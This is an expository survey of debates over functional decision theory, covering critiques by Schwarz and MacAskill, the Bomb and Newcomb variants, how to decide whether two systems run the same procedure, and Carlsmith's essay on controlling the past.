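Schwarz thought the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood. Some possible agents choose A, whether or not they follow FDT, so the agent isn't imagining anything impossible.

Supposing that you were a different kind of agent, like Kocurek's suggestion that an agent imagine running a different function, seems to favour one-boxing but may not give you grounds to cooperate with your twin. It also gives the happier answer in Procreation, because being a different kind of agent would not have changed your father. Yudkowsky and Soares need a supposition that also changes the twin, but Procreation suggests that such a supposition might change too much, including your father.

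Schwarz doubted that the impossible supposition leaves an agent with proper probabilities. An agent who supposes that FDT returns A presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If FDT in fact returns B, some of those axioms entail that it doesn't return A. She is then certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which standard probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that Joyce's theorem about maximising expected utility carries over to FDT. Schwarz replied that the theorem requires coherent probabilities and an agent who, when she supposes an act, takes it to happen. The blackmail case seems to break the second condition, because supposing that FDT returns "refuse" makes an actual refusal unlikely.

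His main objection, that FDT mistakes a useful disposition for a rational act, would stand even if these problems were fixed. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz accepts for the sake of argument that ideally rational agents can bind themselves. An agent who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should then bind herself to one-boxing, and she will later take one box. But on his view she takes it by carrying out a plan like an automaton, not by deciding to, and her only rational decision was the earlier one to bind herself.

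This description doesn't fit an FDT agent well, because she works out what to do when she reaches the boxes. Schwarz recognises that an agent could deliberately choose whichever acts successful agents are disposed to perform, and he groups FDT with other theories of this sort, such as Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents the Bomb case, in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice, and put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would choose Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond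 to your choice.

CDT and EDT tell you to take Right, but FDT tells you to take Left. Let D be the value in dollars that you place on not dying this way. The average costs of the two policies are:

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right: $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D were $10 million, it would cost an average of $10⁻¹⁷.

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy it. He answers the objection that we are never completely certain by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

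In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Hein de Haan argues that taking Left is no different from paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in the city, the hitchhiker also knows her situation and would be $1,000 better off refusing to pay. The comparison is a problem for anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs but thinks it rational to pay the driver. MacAskill avoids the problem by treating payment as the act of someone with a good disposition, not as the right act.

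Another reply is that the horror of the example misleads us, since people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. A commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. But someone who can see the fine waiting in Left must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Taking Left still seems odd, so the objection doesn't rest only on our fear of burning.

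The story also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. One commenter pointed out that if she saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. That policy costs $100 only once in 10²⁴ cases, and the policy form of FDT recommends it. Bomb is therefore a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left.

In that version, an agent who sees the bomb might be the simulation. If she cares about the real agent, what she should do under CDT depends on what she expects to do, as it did in mechanical blackmail. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. Under CDT she should then take Left, to save the real agent $100. If she expects to take Right, she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation, and under CDT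 she should take Right. An agent who cares only about herself should take Right in either case.

### The agent who already sees the bomb

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who commented on a draft of the critique, argued that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities the problem specifies. He compared the agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. A MIRI colleague compared MacAskill's objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed.

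Both comparisons leave out the important fact that the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. The gambler and the passengers made their choices before their bad luck.

The colleague also gave a better comparison, a bet that the loser can refuse to pay. A predictor tosses a fair coin and stakes two dollars against your one. If you win, the predictor pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Someone who would pay after losing gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and someone who would refuse gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the loser should keep the dollar. Many people would think the loser should pay, but perhaps only because the loser agreed to the bet, whereas the agent in Bomb never agreed to anything.

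Demski proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should clearly specify how agents are put into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. In Bomb, the process includes the predictor, who almost never leaves a bomb for someone who would take Left. If the problem were only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right too.

So FDT's advice about the same two boxes depends on how they got there. Schwarz holds that how you got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. McClennen rejected a similar assumption, which he called separability.

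MacAskill thought scoring choices by the prior could give silly advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. If you went by your earlier beliefs, you would choose avocado. Demski answered that the prior is for comparing policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "always choose avocado".

This clears the defence of taking Left of any simple mistake about evidence or probability, but it does not answer an agent who sees the bomb and cares only about what can still happen to her. She can agree that taking Left is the best policy and that she would have committed herself to it in advance. She can also agree that people with this policy almost never see a bomb. None of this makes Left any safer for her now. She has a reason to take it only if she still cares about how things go in the worlds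 where there is no bomb. (*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post that discusses a version called "Bomb*", describes the consideration at work as something like cooperation with one's past self.)

### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill proposes evaluating acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. If we calculate expected utility causally, this gives "global CDT". Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though being cooperative is the right disposition, for example because other people can tell what you are like. In Bomb, the right act is to take Right, although when the predictor ran her simulation it would have been better to be someone who takes Left. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", since the disposition to take Left is rational but the act of taking Left isn't.

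He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to distinguish these things. They most often seem to ask which decision procedure would earn an agent the most over a lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. In chess, checkmate is the standard of success, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. The best procedure for humans would also consist mostly of rules of thumb, because nobody can do the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT for every decision.

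The best procedure also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that any parent would want their daughter to follow FDT. MacAskill would want his daughter to follow CDT if he knew what was in Newcomb's opaque box and she didn't, since she would get an extra $1,000 whatever the box held. He would also want her to follow EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer. A commenter rightly objected that her decision theory could not change her genes.

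Demski replied that we can also evaluate the output of an algorithm for a given input. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left" in Bomb, the simulation would have taken Left and the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb in that box. Global CDT therefore ranks "Left" as the best output and taking Right as the best act, but the agent can take only one box. For Demski, the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts. MacAskill can answer that the agent should follow only the ranking of acts. He might resist Demski's demand because, in Parfit's example of the man who takes the drug, the best thing for the man to do was to make himself act irrationally.

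### Predicting by nationality

MacAskill also argues that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing, even though recommending it was part of FDT's appeal. A predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, for instance by using nationality if Scots tend to take one box and English people two. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill doubts that the intuition in favour of one-boxing ever depended on how the predictor makes her predictions.

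Several commenters were happy to take both boxes in this case. If the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for no English person, an English agent who takes only box B gives up $1,000 and gets nothing. Even under EDT she should take both boxes, because she already knows she is English and her choice gives her no further evidence about box B. MacAskill's example therefore seems to show that the predictor's method affects our intuitions.

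MacAskill's related objection about sharp jumps is harder to dismiss. If a physical process makes people one-box and also puts money in box B, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. But if the process is altered step by step until it is a predictor that models the agent, some tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice to one-boxing, which MacAskill finds implausible.

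Demski and others replied that every theory's advice can change suddenly. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point you switch to another, but the two are almost equally good when you do. In MacAskill's sequence, by contrast, the calculated advantage could jump from $1,000 for two-boxing to $979,000 for one-boxing. FDT avoids this if dependence comes in degrees, so that the value of one-boxing rises gradually as the process becomes more like the agent's reasoning. Its defenders would then have to explain how to measure the degree of dependence.

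### What the average covers

Both critics also question the claim that FDT agents do better. Imagine that 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents face the transparent Newcomb problem, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 990 get $1,000,000 | 10 get $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agents | 10 get $1,001,000 | 990 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

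Among agents who see the same thing, CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents, and $1,000 better if the box is full. Yet FDT agents do far better on average, because far more of them see a full box. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about, and by that measure selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his measure is the better one.

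A comment under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* quotes Caspar Oesterheld's view that there is no agreed way to score decision theories, and that finding one is probably as hard as choosing a theory. The post's author replied that the problem's payoffs are a clear enough measure. But both sides use those payoffs and disagree about which agents to compare.

A dispute in *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, a LessWrong discussion, shows how much depends on when we start counting. A predictor puts either $1 or $100 in a transparent box, which the agent may take or leave. The predictor puts in $1 with 99% probability if the agent would take $1, and $100 with 99% probability if the agent would leave $1. Everyone takes $100 if they see it. The averages are:

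Take $1 if you see it: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

Leave $1 if you see it: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

A defender of EDT replied that an agent who sees $1 does better by taking it. If we judge her choice from a point before she has seen anything or learned the rules, she might be about to play any number of games, some with the opposite rules. Averaging over this game alone therefore relies on knowledge of the rules that she doesn't yet have. A defender of FDT answered that her policy can depend on the rules, so she leaves the $1 only in games like this one. That deals with the opposite rules but, as with No-mega, it leaves unclear why she may consider the rules she has learned but not the $1 she has seen.

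In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, adapting to the rules doesn't help, because a demon fills the opaque box based on what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts in $1,000,000 if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, while people who would one-box get only $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this game less fair or less likely than the original.

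*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that if the demon simulates an FDT agent, she has to deceive the simulation into thinking it faces the original problem. Once we allow deception, someone else could offer "Newcomb's Apology", which pays $1,000,000 to people who would one-box in the original problem. FDT agents then get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. But a demon might not need to deceive anyone if she could learn your disposition another way, such as by watching you play the original game.

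An FDT agent who knew about such demons could allow for them. Let r be the share of these games that are Newcomb's Revenge, with the rest being the original problem, and suppose that the predictions are perfect. Being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in each original game and loses $1,000,000 in each revenge game, so it pays if

(1 − r) × $999,000 > r × $1,000,000

This holds if r is below about 49.97%. If r were higher, under FDT she should take both boxes in the original problem too, since her output there affects both games. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that many people in real life reward us for being trustworthy, while demons like this one are rare. That seems right, but it is a claim about our world, and Schwarz's point was that we need such information to know which disposition does better.

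Topper (2020) studied competition between theories more directly, by testing FDT against other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. Topper argues that FDT does well in classical game theory problems and should extend to human ones. A critic on LessWrong complained that the simulation pitted FDT against CDT and not EDT. EDT agents also cooperate with their twins, so beating CDT there would not show that FDT is the best of the three.

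The result of an evolutionary contest can also depend on what the agents know about each other. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose players meet at random, and a fraction f of them follow FDT while the rest follow CDT. If FDT agents can recognise one another, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else:

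FDT agents: 2f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + f

CDT agents: 1

FDT agents do better and so become more common. Now suppose that nobody can tell who follows which theory. An FDT agent expects 2f from cooperating, since every other FDT agent will also cooperate, and 1 from defecting. She therefore cooperates if f is more than half, and the averages become:

FDT agents: 2f

CDT agents: 3f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 2f

CDT agents now get 1 more than FDT agents, so they spread until FDT agents are no longer a majority. At that point everyone defects and gets 1. While FDT agents were the majority, though, each of them got more than the 1 they would all have got by defecting. A theory can therefore be good to follow even if its followers are outcompeted, because CDT agents profit from the cooperation of others.

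An average over a population helps an engineer who must choose one theory for many agents. It is less clear how much it should matter to an agent who has already seen a bomb or a full box, since most of the results in the average come from agents who saw something else.

Schwarz adds that evolution could have produced the same behaviour by changing what agents want. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own would add the two together. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. Even a CDT agent who cared this much about her twin would therefore have good reason to stay silent. Similarly,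 a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* objects that changing what the agent wants replaces the original problem with an easier one, and that each problem needs a different change. That is a fair point about how to advise a selfish agent. But natural selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons, so it would favour a proud CDT agent who refuses to pay as much as a selfish FDT agent who also refuses.

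## 2018 to 2026: when two systems count as running the same procedure

The proud CDT agent and the selfish FDT agent both refuse to pay the blackmailer, but they don't share a decision function. Machines that look nothing alike may still do the same calculation. FDT's advice depends on which systems share the agent's function, so it is only as clear as the facts about which functions a brain or a computer computes.

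### Two calculators

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that physical behaviour alone does not settle whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator works like ours but displays every answer with the opposite sign, so that entering 2 + 2 gives −4. Perhaps people in that country use the minus sign as we do, and the machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps they write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, and the machine just adds. Its circuits are the same either way. MacAskill concludes that the algorithm a machine runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.

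The same would apply to Newcomb's predictor. The agent should take one box if we interpret the predictor's simulation as having run the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if we interpret it as having run something else.

Philosophers have tried to say when a physical process carries out a particular computation. MacAskill points out that most of their accounts require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, which would mean that most processes run very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function, changing the function's output in a hypothetical would change the economy too, and that effect could outweigh the value of the boxes. Without an account of dependence, he writes, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

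A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, which repeats the objection, proposed that the two calculators run the same algorithm if knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays. This test is useless for sums you can do in your head, because you already know the answer, but an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know her own output. She can suppose that her program returns "one box" and see what that lets her infer about the prediction, whatever notation the predictor used.

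The comments also include a worked case in which you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. Your program is written in C, and your twin's is in a language that swaps the meanings of capital and small letters. If FDT cooperates in your situation, exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout its steps still gives a valid run of FDT, so FDT also cooperates in the blue room. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so your twin cooperates too. The same argument shows that if you defect, your twin defects, so you should cooperate.

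This is a good answer to worries about notation. But as a general definition, "helps you work out" is close to Yudkowsky's 2010 definition, which Drescher showed could lead an agent to two-box to make a digit of pi zero. The twin argument avoids that mistake because it uses only facts about the programs, not anything the agent learned by looking in a box.

Demski replied to MacAskill that other theories have similar problems. EDT, for instance, has trouble with agents who are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. Anyone who thinks a mind is a computation also needs there to be some fact about which computations a brain performs. But a causal decision theorist can leave that question to philosophers of mind, since she doesn't need the answer to choose between boxes.

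### From copies to statistics

Another version of MacAskill's objection about sharp jumps adds a go-between. Suppose a person inspects the process that makes people take one box and puts the money in box B by hand, instead of the process filling the box directly. If she is predicting the agent's choice, FDT's defenders presumably want the agent to take one box. MacAskill asks what they would say if she only half understood what she was doing.

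Neal describes a more realistic sequence, in which a predictor could start by sorting people into a few categories and recording how each group chose. Tracking more attributes would make her more accurate. But once she was recording details of each person's brain, perhaps down to single synapses, nobody would resemble anyone in her records closely enough for general patterns to help. She would need to understand how brains work, and eventually to simulate the person's thoughts, since a choice might depend on whether a pencil breaks.

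FDT's definition gives a clear answer at the start of this sequence and at the end, but not in between:

| The other system | What the definition implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy in the same situation | Both acts depend on one function | Nothing |
| A detailed simulation | The prediction depends on the agent's function, apart from errors | Little, if she knows the error rate |
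| A rough model | The prediction probably depends on her function in part | How strongly |
| Statistics about her group | Her membership of the group creates no dependence | Whether people in the records ran her function |
| A similar but distinct reasoner | Nothing definite | Whether there is any dependence |

Exact copies are the easy case. In an example from *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), three identical simulations of a deterministic agent can each press a green button. If at least two press it, the agent gets $1,000, but each press costs $1. An FDT agent presses because all three will do the same, and she ends up with $997. A CDT agent never presses, because she treats the other two choices as fixed. If she expects neither to press, pressing alone would lose $1, and if she expects both to press, she gets the $1,000 without pressing.

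FDT can give different advice for a predictor who uses simulation and one who uses statistics, even if they are equally accurate. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Suppose this makes her right 70% of the time, the same as a rival who predicts from nationality alone. Against the simulator, FDT values one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $301,000. Against the rival, it recommends taking both boxes. An agent who knew only that the predictor was right 70% of the time could not apply the theory.

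Records of the agent's own past are harder to classify. Suppose the predictor has watched you play 100 rounds of Newcomb's problem, and fills box B if you took one box in more than half of them. She has no model of you, but your earlier choices came from your decision procedure, so on a natural reading her prediction depends on it. Over many rounds, you could exploit her by taking one box only slightly more than half the time, for an average approaching $1,000,500 per round. LessWrong users have disagreed about this case. One proposed a redefinition of subjunctive dependence that would exclude it, arguing that an agent who can change strategy between rounds should not regard the prediction as tied to the present choice. Another replied that the earlier choices came from the same procedure, which is all the original definition requires.

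The published formula seems to favour the redefinition, because by round 101 you remember 100 rounds that you had not played at the start, so your function has a different input. The looser reading is closer to how FDT's defenders talk, but on that reading Schwarz's FDT agent has children because her father faced the same choice.

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* considers reasoners who are similar but distinct, such as the author and the author's brother, or two successive versions of an AI model. The difficulty is in deciding whether your brother's function would return something different if yours did. The post objects that the obvious method, estimating how likely he is to cooperate given that you do, turns FDT into a form of EDT. If a gene goes with two-boxing, and the predictor looks only at the gene, then learning that your function returns "one box" is evidence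 that you lack the gene. You would therefore take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both.

Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. The post describes a smoking problem in which an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your illness now depends on an algorithm's output, so you would give up smoking for the same bad reason as an EDT agent. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, this algorithm doesn't model your choice, but a theory that relies on this difference has to define what modelling a choice involves.

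### The exact-copy worry

One could avoid these hard cases by counting only exact copies as running the same procedure. Some writers worry that FDT already requires this, and that an FDT agent would reliably cooperate only with agents whose source code matched its own.

Research on games between computer programs shows how restrictive that would be. In these games, each player submits a program that can read the other program's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from exploitation, and two copies of it will cooperate. But *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this approach fragile, because any difference in the code leads to defection. If two programmers each wrote a faithful FDT agent, their code would probably differ at least in a variable name, and under this rule the agents would defect against each other.

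FDT counts two systems as running the same procedure if they compute the same function, even when they do so by different steps, as two sorting programs can. This definition is hard to apply in practice, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An agent can be certain about exact copies and some other special cases. In all other cases she needs a way to reason under uncertainty, which FDT doesn't supply.

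Programs can also cooperate without establishing whether they are the same. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, even if the opponent's code is quite different from its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this test is still all or nothing, since FairBot either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't. It describes logical induction as a possible refinement. This method assigns prices to unproved mathematical statements, as if they were stocks, and revises them as a slow deductive process proves more theorems. An agent could use such prices as probabilities that an opponent will cooperate. But FairBot needs to read its opponent's code, which people facing Newcomb's predictor cannot do.

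*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether a language model, DeepSeek-V3, could write programs that cooperate with code similar, but not identical, to their own. In ten runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two programs, written separately, cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Programs that copied their opponent's last move would also do this, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

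### Similarity as a number

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree of similarity, b, between 0 and 1. It is the probability that, if one agent switched strategy, the other would make the same switch rather than carry on as before. A shared strategy is a "similarity equilibrium" if no agent expects to gain by switching, given the chance that others would switch too. When b is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the agents are exact copies, and in equilibrium they play whichever shared strategy is best for them.

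Take again the prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. If both are cooperating, an agent compares:

Keep cooperating: 2

Switch to defecting: b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

If both are defecting, she compares:

Keep defecting: 1

Switch to cooperating: b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least one half, and defection if b is at most one half. With the dollar payoffs of the psychological twins, the threshold is 0.1%. Kundu and colleagues also prove that in a two-player game, a similarity equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most (1 − b) times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the example above, this bound is 0.15 when b is 0.95.

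The number alone does not settle what to do, because the agent also needs to know how the other player behaves when he doesn't match her. Suppose he matches her 60% of the time:

| | If he otherwise defects | If he otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| Defect | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |

She should cooperate under the first assumption and defect under the second. Kundu and colleagues gave language models a similarity score and found both assumptions in their reasoning, though the models more often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and one defected at every level. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so an agent's willingness to treat another as similar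 is poor evidence that the two are similar.

The researchers calculate their scores by comparing agents' answers to standard test questions. The scores measure correlation, and the researchers link reasoning from correlation mainly to EDT. An FDT agent could use such a score to judge how strongly a rough model tracks her, but only after establishing that the correlation is of the right kind, since two people with the same gene might also give similar answers.

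### A match that one can test

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, tries to identify the right kind of correlation without saying what makes two algorithms the same. Its agent decides as follows:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and its expected value.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match the agent's own decision process.
3. For each one, find the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also sets the matching process, and allow for the chance that the match isn't real.
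4. Adopt the best of these policies if it beats CDT's act. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

Two functions f and g match if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)) for the inputs that matter. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs, so the calculators match whatever the foreign minus sign means. The US economy is excluded because nobody knows of a match with it that an agent could use to get more of what she wants.

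In Newcomb's problem, let m be the probability that the predictor really runs a perfect simulation of the agent. If she doesn't, let c be the expected contents of box B, whatever the agent does:

One-boxing: m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × c

Two-boxing: m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × (c + $1,000)

One-boxing is better if m is above 0.1%. Its value rises with m, so if m rises gradually, the value needn't make the jump that MacAskill found implausible. The post accepts advice that switches more than once. An agent who could detect whether she was in the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

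The post recommends finding matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, feeding two systems many inputs to find one where they differ, and running randomised trials on anyone who claims to be a predictor. These methods can distinguish a simulation from a gene. If you raised the amount in box A to $2,000,000, the agent would take both boxes and a good simulation would predict that, but her gene would stay the same.

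Such tests show that two systems agree over a range of inputs, but not what would happen if a fixed function gave a different output for the same input. The post therefore replaces FDT's logical dependence with a well-chosen correlation, which may be all an agent needs in practice. This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because m represents uncertainty about whether a match exists, and for a rough model there may be no definite fact about whether it matches. The post also acknowledges that the method fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best policy.

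### Forgetting what one knows

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) instead treats dependence as partly a matter of what the agent knows. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose A or B. A predictor truthfully tells Ann that Ben will choose A, and tells Ben that Ann will choose the same as he does. Ann should treat Ben's choice as fixed, while Ben should treat Ann's as varying with his. If Leong is right, an agent can make a decision without settling whether two physical systems "really" share a function.

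To evaluate an act that the agent's function f doesn't return, Leong would replace f with another function, f′, that does return it. The agent then substitutes f′ in every process linked to her own. This avoids the counterpossible supposition that f itself returns that act, but f′ must resemble f in ways that Leong calls "as of yet unstated". The hypothetical may depend on whether f′ differs from f only in this one choice or reasons differently throughout. Kocurek doubts that any single measure of similarity will suit every problem, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which measures earn them the most.

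Sometimes the agent already knows too much for there to be more than one consistent possibility. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, anyone who sees a full box must be going to take one box. Leong would have her erase what she knows about her decision, and therefore also the fact that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities remain:

One-boxer: sees a full box and gets $1,000,000

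Two-boxer: sees an empty box and gets $1,000

So she should take one box. But the predictor has to work out how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, which no two-boxer can ever see. Leong suggests that the predictor simulates the agent's response to an input describing that impossible situation.

A critic who judges from the local standpoint will object that the erased fact matters most. Leong accepts that erasing it changes the problem slightly, and widens the agent's concern from the person who sees the million to whoever is there at the end. The method therefore shows how to reason from the global standpoint, but gives no reason to adopt that standpoint to someone who doesn't already hold it.

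*Operationalizing FDT* defines a logical do-operator that cuts the arrows into the function's output, discards every observation downstream of that output, and then sets its value. This forgetting is needed because, in FDT's graph, the agent may already have seen something that depends on her function's output. An ordinary causal graph doesn't require it, since everything downstream of an act lies in the future and the agent hasn't observed it yet.

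The post's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, with rescue worth 1,000 and payment costing 1. The agent is already in town:

| | Remember being in town | Forget being in town |
|---|---|---|
| Output "pay" | 1,000 − 1 = 999 | 1,000 − 1 = 999 |
| Output "refuse" | 1,000 | 0 |

She pays only if she forgets downstream facts. Cutting the arrows makes no difference here, but it does in a version of the blackmail letter problem. Suppose you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no effect on whether you die. You burn the money if you only forget downstream facts, but keep it if you also cut the arrows. The post leaves open which rule is better.

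The agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph. A graph implies that some facts are independent once she knows certain others, so she checks these implications against her own probabilities and revises the graph until they match. This method could assign a rough model some degree of dependence without settling whether it runs "the same" algorithm. But she can't learn about dependence from probabilities close to 0 or 1, so for facts she already knows, she must use the probabilities she had before she learned them. Logical induction might provide these, since its earlier probabilities record what she believed before each proof.

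Another suggestion is to compare the lengths of proofs. If L is the length of the shortest proof of a statement, A and B are related when

L(A) + L(B) > L(A and B)

In other words, their proofs share steps. This approach works even for facts the agent already knows. A commenter objected that having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove, so it can detect only positive relations, and the agent could not represent one fact as counting against another.

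The results of independence tests are also often consistent with several graphs whose arrows point in different directions. The author hopes that richer graphs will usually settle the direction. FDT needs them to, because an agent who drew the arrow from the prediction to her own output would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes. For now the direction comes from the intuitive guess, and the author says a proper formalisation would have to work without that guess.

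### Ruling out impossible worlds

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* returns to the supposition that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and lists five things it could mean. Read literally, it implies that no number equals itself. It could also mean that addition has a single exception, that "+" stands for another operation, that "1048" names another number, or that the two sides of the equation use different bases. Supposing that FDT returns "two boxes" is just as ambiguous. The agent could be imagining one exceptional output, a different theory under the same name, or a change in logic.

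The post proposes discarding any world in which 0 = 1 is provable, because such a world is "contaminated". If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1, so we discard that world. Supposing that FDT recommends one-boxing leads to no such contradiction, so we keep that world, and the agent takes one box.

The author thinks the idea probably won't work. FDT has no complete set of axioms for attempting these proofs, and failing to prove that a world is consistent doesn't show that it is contaminated. A more basic problem is that the test keeps whatever the theory already recommends. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the one-boxing world would be the contaminated one and the agent would take both boxes. An agent who is still deciding needs to know how much she would get from each option, but the test discards all but one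 option before she can compare them.

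## 2021 to 2026: whether the standpoint needs a claim about what the agent is

An agent holding a blackmail letter might not see why she should care which systems run her decision procedure, even if someone could say exactly which ones do. People who refuse to pay rarely get such letters, but she already has one. Some of FDT's defenders have come to think they can answer her only by making an unusual claim about what an agent is, or about what exists.

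### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked in a 2021 essay whether you can control the past. He imagined two perfect copies of a deterministic AI, light-years apart in identical rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, so each can make a message appear on the other's whiteboard by writing it on its own whiteboard. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. Carlsmith thinks even a copy that cares only about itself would be crazy to keep the $1,000.

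Carlsmith then applied the idea to the past. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's program and Friday's inputs determine what you do, so if you cooperate, it was already true on Monday that the program would cooperate. He thinks you control what was true on Monday about as much as anyone in a deterministic world controls the future, although you don't change it.

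He also imagined practising Newcomb's problem with play money. You find box B full whenever you take one box and empty whenever you take both, and no trick or last-minute change of mind fools the predictor. After enough rounds, you would feel that you could decide what the box contained. The smoking problem is harder to practise. If half of all people have the lesion, and you abstain in a million practice lives, then either you keep being born without the lesion, and seem to control it after all, or the correlation no longer holds.

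Soares thought Carlsmith made this control sound more magical than it is. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, he objected to using "you" for a single body, writing, "You are the pattern, not the meat." In his view, if two bodies run the same mind and have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you, and both bodies move when you act.

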